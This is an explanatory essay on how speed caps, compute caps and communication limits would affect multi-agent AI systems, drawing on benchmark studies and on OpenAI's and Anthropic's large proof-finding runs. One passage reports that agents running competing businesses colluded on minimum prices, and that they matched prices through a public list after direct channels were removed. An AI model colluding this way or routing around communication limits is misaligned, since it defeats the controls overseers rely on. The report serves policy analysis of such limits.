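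Experiments on this question usually limit how many tokens a run may use, whereas a speed cap limits only how fast the tokens are produced. An instance running at human speed, 6 tokens per second, can complete the same line of thought as a faster one if its operator is willing to wait. The experiments therefore show what an operator loses when time is short. At 6 tokens per second, an instance can write 21,600 tokens in an hour, about 518,000 in a day and 3.6 million in a week.

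A common experiment compares one long run with ten runs that are each a tenth as long. An instance running at 60 tokens per second, an ordinary speed in 2026, writes as many tokens in a day as ten instances capped at 6. The experiment therefore approximates a comparison between one uncapped instance and ten capped ones with the same deadline. It may understate what an operator could do under a speed cap, because the cap would allow more than ten copies.

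Under a compute cap, making more attempts leaves less computation for each one. Nitarach's contest entries had a similar constraint because all the attempts shared one chip. With the smaller model gpt-oss-20b, three runs with eight attempts per problem solved an average of 31 problems per run. A run with 32 attempts per problem solved only 26, because each attempt had less time and the accuracy of individual attempts fell from 61 to 52 percent. Under a speed cap alone, an operator with spare chips could make more attempts without reducing the computation for each one.

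### One long run or ten short ones

In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two universities published the most detailed of these comparisons. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The tasks came from five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 tasks carried out through a computer's command line
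- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering tasks
- FrontierMath: 12 advanced mathematics problems
- HealthBench: 100 difficult medical conversations
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions

Each model attempted every task ten times. It could submit answers repeatedly within a run, and in half the runs it was told whether each submission was correct. When its context filled up, a summary replaced the older material. The researchers used these runs to estimate how the model would have done if the same total number of tokens had been used in one run or split across two, five or ten. A task counted as solved if any run produced a correct answer within its share of the tokens.

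| Benchmark | Total tokens per task | Solved with one long run | Solved with ten short runs | Total at which ten short runs overtook one long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
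| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

At the largest budgets, ten short runs did better on average than one longer run on all five benchmarks. The gains were large on the two question-answering benchmarks and much smaller on the other three, where models worked step by step with tools. On FrontierMath, the gain was a third of one problem.

Dividing the totals in the last column by ten gives the length each short run needed before ten of them could compete with one long run. That length was about 22,000 tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, 900,000 to a million for FrontierMath and 2.3 to 3 million for SWE-Bench Pro. If every token were output, a capped instance would need about an hour for the exam questions, about two days for FrontierMath and four to six days for SWE-Bench Pro. The real times would be shorter, because the totals also include tokens that the model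 only read.

The long runs often consisted of repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90 percent of the benefit of resubmitting. Separate copies could make many of those submissions at the same time, which may be why short runs did so well on that test.

The scoring method favors separate attempts because it counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, as if a perfect checker had picked the answer. The HealthBench gain is also doubtful because an AI model graded the answers, and its scores differed widely from those of stronger graders. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, since the grader was about as likely to score too high as too low. But when only one answer out of ten has to pass, a score that is too high can turn a failure into a success, while one that is too low often makes no difference. On Humanity's Last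 Exam, the grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so grading errors can't explain the gain there.

Newer models tended to gain less from separate attempts on every benchmark. A rank correlation of −1 between release date and gain would mean that every newer model gained less than every older one. The correlation was −0.73 on TerminalBench, −0.60 on FrontierMath, −0.47 on both HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and −0.33 on SWE-Bench Pro. These figures are rough because they cover only six models.

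On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Opus 4.6 also did worse on TerminalBench. A likely reason is that these models made good use of the later part of a long run. Newer models also solve more tasks in a single run, which leaves less room for improvement, but that can't explain why splitting the budget made their results worse. The 12 FrontierMath problems are too few to be sure, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. If the trend continues, a speed cap will reduce performance more with each generation of models, at least for operators who rely on separate attempts.

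### Long chains of simple steps

A small error rate can ruin a long calculation. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes 100 steps without error 37 percent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 tries. If three instances voted on every step and their errors were independent, they would complete all 1,000 steps correctly about 74 percent of the time.

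In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a deliberately easy task. They gave a model a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task therefore required no special knowledge or planning.

In the voting test, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered each turn several times without writing out its reasoning, and the most common total became its final answer. The researchers set the number of votes so that voting used about as many tokens as one answer with written reasoning. With one word per turn, voting improved the results only slightly, which suggests that the instances were making the same mistakes. With two words per turn, voting was far less accurate than written reasoning. Without written reasoning, the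 model usually failed to add even two numbers in one turn, so most of the votes were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words leading models could process in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not process more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 processed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Because of the cost, they ran only 20 to 50 trials for each leading model, compared with 100 for the Gemma models.

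This is good evidence that voting can't replace sequential reasoning, but it doesn't show that copies are useless for the task. Adding up a long list can in theory be done in parallel, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, so instances could divide the list instead of voting on the answer.

Longer reasoning also beats majority voting in the benchmark scores that Liu and colleagues cite, but separate attempts do better when tests can pick out a correct answer. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compares two versions of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B on coding tasks, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly. Eight direct answers, filtered by tests, came within 0.2 percentage points of one reasoned answer on MBPP+. They were 1.3 points behind on HumanEval+ and 1.3 points ahead on LiveCodeBench. For short programs like these, a few quick attempts and a good test can replace most of the longer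 reasoning.

### Improving an answer or starting again

A model can also extend a line of thought by repeatedly revising its answer. Rance, Pizzati and colleagues compared revision with separate attempts in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (September 2026), using 400 olympiad questions, 39 harder mathematics questions and 100 game problems. They tested three methods of revision, in which a model could summarize its last answer and try again, criticize its answer and correct it, or repeatedly combine answers from a pool of 12. They tested each method with GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B, for a total of 27 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

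Revision often stopped producing new ideas. On average, 53.8 percent of the runs got stuck within their first four rounds, which means they kept giving similar answers and had less than a 10 percent chance of moving away from them at each step. With GPT OSS 120B, 60 separate attempts included a correct answer to 82.8 percent of the olympiad questions. The three revision methods reached between 80.0 and 84.3 percent with the same number of answers. These figures count a question as solved if any answer was correct, so they again assume a perfect checker.

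This result suggests that an operator under a speed cap is better off running copies. If each answer takes 10,000 tokens, 60 instances working at human speed can each write one in 28 minutes. One instance would need 28 hours to write all 60 in sequence and would gain almost nothing from the extra time.

Revision was more useful when it switched at random among the three models. Across the experiments, revision with switching solved 3.3 percentage points more problems than separate attempts drawn from the same mixture of models. On one olympiad question, GPT OSS 120B kept giving the same wrong answer. Gemma's answer was also wrong but used a different approach. When GPT OSS 120B had to reconcile the two, it found its mistake and reached the correct answer two rounds later.

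Rance and colleagues treated each long chain of reasoning as a single answer, so their results don't show what happens when a model is allowed to think longer before answering. They also didn't test the leading models, which McFadyen and colleagues found make better use of long runs.

The method that combined answers from a pool produced its 60 answers in only five rounds. With the mixture of models, it solved 87.2 percent of the olympiad questions, the best result of the three methods. At 10,000 tokens per answer, 12 capped instances could finish in about 2.3 hours, but they would have to read one another's work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the gains from separate attempts soon level off and that small teams sharing their work usually do better, which the next section examines.

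## Does a team that communicates do better than separate agents?

People who think a speed cap is nearly useless and people who want to limit communication both expect copies to achieve more when they share their work, as Wang and colleagues' small teams usually did. But a team can do better than isolated agents and still do worse than one agent with the whole token budget, so a useful experiment has to compare all three.

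### Five ways to organize the same work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this comparison at Google with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same and changed only how the agents were organized:

- Single: one agent does everything in sequence.
- Independent: several agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs together.
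- Centralized: a coordinator assigns work to the other agents, checks their results and combines them.
- Decentralized: the agents message one another directly and try to agree.
- Hybrid: a coordinator directs the work, and the agents can also message one another.

The tasks came from six benchmarks. The table shows the average share of tasks solved on five of them. The last column gives the result for the best of the three communicating arrangements.

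| Benchmark | Type of task | One agent | Independent agents | Best communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 21% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
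| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The communicating team beat the independent agents on all five benchmarks and solved twice as many PlanCraft tasks. It beat the single agent on only three, and by a wide margin only on Finance Agent. The sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, tests command-line tasks. Independent agents solved 35.0 percent of them, about the same as the single agent's 34.4 percent, while a centralized team solved only 27.8 percent.

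However, the final step joined the independent agents' outputs without voting on, testing or comparing them, so nothing removed the wrong answers. This may explain part of the gap. The results don't show that a communicating team would beat separate attempts when a good test can pick out the best one.

On Finance Agent, a centralized team raised the success rate by 80.8 percent relative to a single agent. The single agent searched news and company filings one after another and covered too little. In the team, one agent read news about regulation, another read the filings, a third assessed the effect on the company's operations, and a coordinator combined their findings.

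On PlanCraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the tasks being sequential, but the team in this example also divided the work poorly. The result suggests that running copies of a speed-capped system would not help it with such tasks, but the cap would not make the system weaker in this way, because an operator could avoid the loss by using one agent.

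The fixed budget also hurt the teams. A trial used 4,800 tokens on average, which a team of up to four agents had to share. One instance would write that many in about 13 minutes at 6 tokens per second. As with Nitarach's contest entries, a speed cap alone would not force an operator with spare chips to split a fixed budget among agents. The study also measured success, not wall-clock time, so a team that solved the same tasks in half the time would have scored no better.

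### How errors spread

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of the study's first version, Kim and Liu (2026) described this amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

The revised paper defines the figure more narrowly, as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the tokens in each run's records. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent agents, for example, failed on 63 percent of tasks on average and single agents on 53 percent. After the researchers controlled for other differences between the arrangements, error amplification by itself had no statistically significant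 effect on success, although it did more harm on tasks that a single agent already did well.

A coordinator's checks still prevented some kinds of mistakes. Independent agents left out a needed fact or earlier result in 24.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for centralized teams. Contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 percent. But communication also created new errors, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. These occurred in 1.8 percent of cases in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, where agents followed a coordinator and also communicated with one another.

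### When extra agents stop helping

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Coordination adds about as much overhead on an easy task as on a hard one, but an easy task leaves less room for improvement. Predictions based on this threshold were correct for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

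The 45 percent figure is less certain than it appears. The researchers calculated it from two estimated effects. The general effect of adding agents was too small to distinguish from zero, and the other effect was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark.

The final version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In it, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle. Several other figures changed between the first version and the revision:

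| | First version | Revised study |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations tested | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4 | 6 |
| Largest gain from a team | 80.9% | 80.8% |
| Losses on PlanCraft | 39 to 70% | 39 to 70% |
| Share of variation in performance that the statistical model explains | 51% | 37%, or 41% with a different measure of model ability |
| Cases in which the model picks the best arrangement | 87% | 87% |

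The added benchmarks made performance harder to predict across different kinds of task, but the model still worked well for choosing an arrangement when it had already covered that kind of task.

Teams may still be useful as models improve. A single agent will pass the 45 percent threshold on more and more tasks, but operators will also give better models harder tasks. People who worry about large numbers of copies are mostly concerned with things that one copy usually can't do. The threshold is no reason to expect teams to fail at those, but they still might, as the centralized team's poor result on Terminal-Bench shows.

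Kim and colleagues also tried teams of up to nine agents with two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while centralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. Across the study, the total number of turns (one round of reasoning and response by an agent) grew with the number of agents n roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

According to this formula, doubling a large team more than triples the total number of turns, so each agent has to take more turns. If the budget is fixed, each agent soon has too little left for thinking as the team grows.

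*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise reports that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and that coordination overhead dominated in larger teams. Token use is little evidence of how good the applications were. Neither result can safely be extended to teams with several layers of coordinators, and some proof-finding runs in 2026 used as many as 10,000 agents.

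### A shared search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test with much larger teams and budgets. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, could talk with the others on a shared forum, and reviewed other agents' findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents search assigned sections of code without contact with one another.

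With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 in 6.5 million. That is about 10 flaws per million tokens for the team and 3 for the separate agents. However, Anthropic had told the separate agents to search the core code, while the team could look anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core code. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. By Anthropic's rounded figures, the team still found about five per million tokens, although it may have spent many of its tokens elsewhere.

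Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results. The team missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Each method evidently searched places that the other didn't. The team's members built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this approach will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because the team was also free to choose where to look. A fairer comparison would give the separate agents the same freedom, or give the team the same assignments.

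A speed cap would not have slowed this search much. At 6 tokens per second each, 45 agents would write 27 million tokens in about 28 hours, at a combined 270 tokens per second. The team found new flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout. If ten times as many capped agents could divide the code equally well, they would finish in under three hours.

### Copies that make the same choice

The agents in the flaw search specialized even though they had identical instructions. In other experiments, Anthropic's agents behaved far more alike. When 30 copies of a model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 therefore had at least a 35 percent chance of having chosen the same name, even though they could have used almost any name.

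Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction without giving them a subject, and they repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in another group each had to build something impressive as a separate project. More than half built a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light) or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

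Agents that behave alike can overload shared resources. In one run, agents competing for limited computing capacity all began checking the queue about 30 times per second. They sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on rules might prevent such failures, depending on the agents' instructions and how readily the model collaborates.

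Copies that think alike can also coordinate without messages. Anthropic had agents run competing businesses, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny through a public list. A communication limit would therefore have to cover what agents can observe as well as what they can send.

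Anthropic expects less conformity in ordinary use, because agents will have different histories and will run on different models. But mixing models does not always help. In a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized teams scored 2 points higher. Rance and colleagues improved results by switching among models, but this may depend on having each model revise the same answer instead of giving each one a separate role.

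### Facts that only one member knows

A team can have all the information it needs and still make the wrong decision. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favor one option, but facts known only to individual members show that another is better. Human groups tend to return to discussing what everyone already knows.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents. Each group discussed the evidence and then voted between two options in a decision about hiring, investment or buying property. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models scored between 17 and 36 percent, worse than random guessing, because the shared evidence favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

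The models could evidently judge the evidence, so the problem was in sharing it. Either an agent didn't mention its decisive fact, or the others gave that fact too little weight. In *Why one AI is better than four*, Azhar and Warren (2026) report a related loss from an earlier test they ran. Blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

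An operator under a speed cap can give one instance all the facts if they fit in one context, since a cap on output doesn't slow reading. A larger project has to rely on agents recognizing which of their facts matter to others, and most models were bad at that in this test.

### Naam's case that teams add speed more than ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that people expect too much from large teams. He distinguishes speed from intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. More agents can get through many problems sooner, but he thinks they do much less to make harder problems solvable. The gains in intelligence shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether.

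His main evidence is a comparison of the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in models of AI research that predict an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving itself. He scales each curve so that the gain from one to ten agents equals one unit. At 100 agents, the assumed gains are far above the measured ones, and at a billion agents they are larger by orders of magnitude. He also cites figures from OpenAI, where researchers each used 124 times as many tokens but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

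The curve for a billion agents is an extrapolation, since nobody has run an experiment near that scale. The OpenAI figures are only indirect evidence about teams, because tokens per researcher don't show how many agents worked together, and experiments also need chips. Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like, that the returns may change, and that it is harder to judge whether teams can produce conceptual breakthroughs. He proposes a natural experiment that could change his mind, using newly released data from Anthropic, and predicts the outcome.

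The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa takes the opposite view. He argues in *AI Colonies Are Coming* (2026) that the frontier of AI is now what a colony of models can accomplish together rather than what each can do alone.

Naam's argument supports a speed cap less than its skeptical tone suggests, because he accepts that teams can make up the lost speed on many problems. If he is right, a large team of capped copies could quickly do work that one copy could eventually have done alone, such as checking a large body of code. The team would be much less able to solve problems that one copy could never solve. The cap would still delay any long chain of reasoning.

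### Improvement between model generations

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, questions how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving. Better models may also work better in teams, which would change the returns that Naam measures. Anthropic's game-building experiment gives some evidence of this.

Anthropic directed teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based open-world fantasy game for web browsers. Each team had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository, where agents could propose changes and merge them into the main version. The parts of a game depend on one another, unlike flaws in separate files, so one agent's change can break another's work.

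The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, coordinated badly. Their teams merged a much smaller share of proposals as the number of agents rose from 10 to 80. In the largest teams, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 proposals and Opus 4.6 agents 980, but they completed few of them. Proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged a high share of its proposals while its agents also did substantial work on shared files, so they seem to have learned to work together.

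All the games were still bad, with confusing interfaces that were hard to learn. Merging more code suggests better coordination, but it doesn't show that a team can make something a single agent couldn't. The experiment is consistent with Naam's view on this point. Anthropic attributes the poor quality to the models' lack of taste in games, and a larger team wouldn't fix that if all its members lacked taste too.

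Mythos 5's score on the hidden-profile tasks is a clearer improvement, because those tasks have right answers. If that score reflects a lasting change, estimates from older models understate how well future teams will combine scattered information. But *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that more capable models were not reliably more cooperative. It tested eight widely used models in a setting where agents were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping others. Anthropic also concludes that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring better coordination.

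People may have to do less of the organizing themselves. The management researcher Ethan Mollick had expected that getting agents to work as a group would take careful design, like building a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he now thinks he was wrong and that AI can also learn to organize work. In Anthropic's game experiment, assigning roles or naming one agent as chief executive made little difference compared with telling the agents to form teams, while the choice of model mattered much more.

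### Tasks that reward communication

Communication helps most when agents can work separately for long periods but one agent's result changes what another should do. An analyst's warning about a lawsuit may change which company filings a colleague reads, and a tool that one agent builds to find flaws can help all the others. These teams also work well under a speed cap, because their members spend little time waiting. At 6 tokens per second, a 100-token message takes about 17 seconds to write, so an agent that sends one every hour spends less than half a percent of its time writing messages.

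If an agent has to send such a message after every 100 tokens of its own work, it spends half its time writing messages. The other agents may also have to wait for each message. Planning in small dependent steps requires this kind of frequent communication, and one agent with the whole problem in its context usually does better at it.

When a program can test each answer, communication mainly helps agents avoid duplicate work, a particular risk for copies that tend to make the same choices. Short notes like the ones Carlini's agents used to claim tasks are enough for this. An operator could get much the same result without messages by assigning each agent its own part of the search.

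Large software projects are harder to classify, because the amount of communication they need depends on how cleanly the designers separate the parts. Agents that each own a few files can work almost independently until somebody changes something that all the files rely on. Older models failed at this even with a forum and a shared repository, so limiting their communication would have barely reduced their performance. A limit would hurt Sonnet 5 more, and its effect is likely to grow as models get better at working on the same code.

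## Large proof-finding runs examined under each of the three limits

The teams in these experiments had at most 80 agents. In September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once to settle a famous mathematical problem, and published enough figures to estimate how a speed cap, a compute cap or a communication limit would have changed the run.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds growing without bound in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The result settles one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes in 2000.

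OpenAI began on September 1 with all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could communicate with each other. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two claiming that flows stay smooth and two claiming that they can break down. OpenAI gave the two sides to separate groups so it didn't have to guess which was right.

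Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem. Working together for about 50 hours, they showed that a flow can break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the friction inside a fluid. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and included the Euler result in the prompts.

The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, which the staff passed on in follow-up prompts. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. When a further trained version of the model became available during the run, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

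The successful group ran on the order of 10,000 agents at once. It reached the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours writing and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 the two mathematicians had constructed a flow that breaks down under the Euler equations with an irregular force, and the remaining problem was to do the same with a smooth force. The 88 hours therefore cover only the last part of a chain of discoveries that took people years.

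### The run at human speed

Spread evenly over the agents and the time, the output comes to about 41 tokens per second each, or seven times human speed:

130,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41

At 6 tokens per second, the same 10,000 agents would have needed about 25 days to write as much. OpenAI would have needed about 68,000 agents to finish in 88 hours at that speed.

Money would not have prevented this, because the cost of a run depends mainly on how many tokens the agents write. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, whether 10,000 or 68,000 agents wrote the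 tokens.

Serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, is the harder obstacle. At 6 tokens per second, a chain can reach at most 1.9 million tokens in 88 hours, while the average agent in OpenAI's run wrote 13 million. Much of that was probably exploration that other agents could have done in parallel, but OpenAI has not published the length of the longest chain, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 68,000 capped agents would have met the deadline.

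The agents had to solve the Euler problem before OpenAI could put the solution in the Navier–Stokes prompts. If the 88 hours include the 50 spent on Euler, as the dates suggest, at most 38 hours passed between the two results. Under the cap, both stages could have finished on schedule only if the longest chain was at most 1.1 million tokens leading to the Euler result and about 820,000 after it.

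A cap would probably also slow the exchange of ideas. On average, an agent wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent, which took 20 minutes at 41 tokens per second and would take more than two hours at 6. If each agent did that much work before passing an idea on, the idea could pass through about 270 agents in 88 hours at the original speed, but only about 40 under the cap.

The figure of 41 tokens per second is uncertain. OpenAI moved agents between problems, so their number changed during the run, and the 130 billion tokens may include the work of groups that didn't find the proof. If 10,000 agents had written all the tokens in the last 38 hours, they would have averaged 95 tokens per second. The estimate of 68,000 capped agents doesn't depend on how many agents were running, because it uses only the total output and the total time, but the estimate of 25 days does, because it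 assumes 10,000 agents throughout.

The averages also include time agents spent waiting. OpenAI has not published the speed of its internal model, but if it wrote at 71 tokens per second, the speed Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra, the average agent was writing only 58 percent of the time. Agents would have spent some of the remaining time waiting for programs to finish, which takes no longer under a speed cap. If all the waiting was for programs, the capped run would take about 27 days. Waiting for other agents' results would lengthen in proportion to writing time, so if all the waiting was for other agents, the capped run would take 43 days.

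All these estimates assume the capped team would need the same number of tokens. A team of 68,000 would probably need more, since the additional agents have to coordinate with the others, and nobody has measured the overhead at that size.

### The run under a compute cap

Aguirre's proposed ceiling is 10^20 FLOP per second for each connected system. For a model of the size assumed earlier, with 10^12 active parameters, the output alone required

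410,000 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 8 × 10^17 FLOP per second

This is less than one percent of the ceiling. It is even slightly below his reporting level of 10^18.

Reading would add to the total. If the agents read eight new tokens for every one they wrote, the run needed about 7 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 7 percent of the ceiling. To reach the ceiling, they would have had to read about 120 new tokens for every one they wrote. Agents that use tools return to the same long context many times, but operators normally store the results of earlier reading so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it.

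An independent estimate in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) is in the same range. It puts the computation for solving the Navier–Stokes problem at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of about $2.7 million. Over 88 hours, that averages 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or 2 percent of the ceiling. Binder calls the underlying data highly uncertain, but a tenfold error would not change the conclusion.

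Under Aguirre's rule, a regulator would also have to count groups whose findings reached the successful group through the Codex summaries. Even if the 300 billion tokens from all the problems counted, generating them would take only 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Including eight tokens read for each one written would bring the total to about a sixth of the ceiling. His separate limit of 10^27 FLOP per output would not have mattered much either, because Binder's estimate for the whole run is less than a thousandth of that.

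To slow the run as much as the speed cap, stretching the writing to 25 days, a compute cap would have had to be set at 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second. That is about 1/800 of Aguirre's ceiling and, by his figures, the combined rating of roughly 120 Nvidia H100 chips.

### The run under a communication limit

A communication limit would have affected this run more directly, because messages and shared results were part of almost every step OpenAI describes. The effect depends on the rule:

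- If agents could work only in groups of ten with no links between groups, OpenAI could not have run either the 10,000-agent group or the Euler group of nearly 100. It also could not have used Codex to pass insights between groups.
- If each agent could send one message a day, it would have sent three or four in 88 hours, compared with an average of 270. Even a limit of one per hour would have cut the total by about two thirds.
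- If messages could contain at most 400 characters, agents could have told one another about a useful lemma but could not have sent its proof in one piece. OpenAI has not said how long the messages were, so this rule might have changed a great deal or very little.
- If a person had to approve everything one agent received from another, somebody would have had to read 2.7 million messages. Passing on the Euler result would still have been practical, because OpenAI's staff had already seen it and chosen to use it. The Codex summaries might also have passed, depending on how closely staff read them.

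OpenAI does not say what the agents kept when they moved to the new version of the model. A rule that treated a handover to a fresh instance as communication could have forced them to start again or to continue from the notes a person had approved.

However, it is unclear how much the communication helped. OpenAI has not published a comparison with 10,000 agents working separately, and it kept the groups partly isolated so that they would explore different approaches. A strict limit would have prevented the run as OpenAI describes it, but agents might still have found the proof.

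| Limit | Rule applied | Effect on the Navier–Stokes run | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap | 6 tokens per second for each agent | At least 25 days with 10,000 agents; possibly 88 hours with about 68,000 | Whether any dependent chain exceeded 1.9 million tokens |
| Compute cap | 10^20 FLOP per second for the connected system | None, since output needed about 8 × 10^17 and reading might raise this to 7 × 10^18 | The size of the model and how much the agents read |
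| Communication limit | A person must approve everything one agent receives from another | No free exchange among 10,000 agents, though staff could still pass on the Euler result | Whether separate agents could have found the proof |

### Two formalizations of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic has completed a similar task twice with teams of different sizes, which gives a better idea of what extra agents add. The task was to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalizing it means rewriting it in full detail so that Lean can check it, which mathematicians had expected to take years.

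In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and used about 6 billion output tokens (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run, in which 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours with a third as many tokens and produced a proof one seventh as long.

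| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Wall-clock time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Combined output per second | About 6,300 tokens | About 19,400 tokens |
| Time for 1,000 agents at 6 tokens per second | 11.6 days | 93 hours |
| Longest chain that fits the original time at that speed | 5.7 million tokens | 620,000 tokens |

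The second run was about nine times faster because it needed a third as many tokens and wrote three times as many per second. It used at least ten times as many agents, so the average agent wrote far fewer tokens per second than in the first run.

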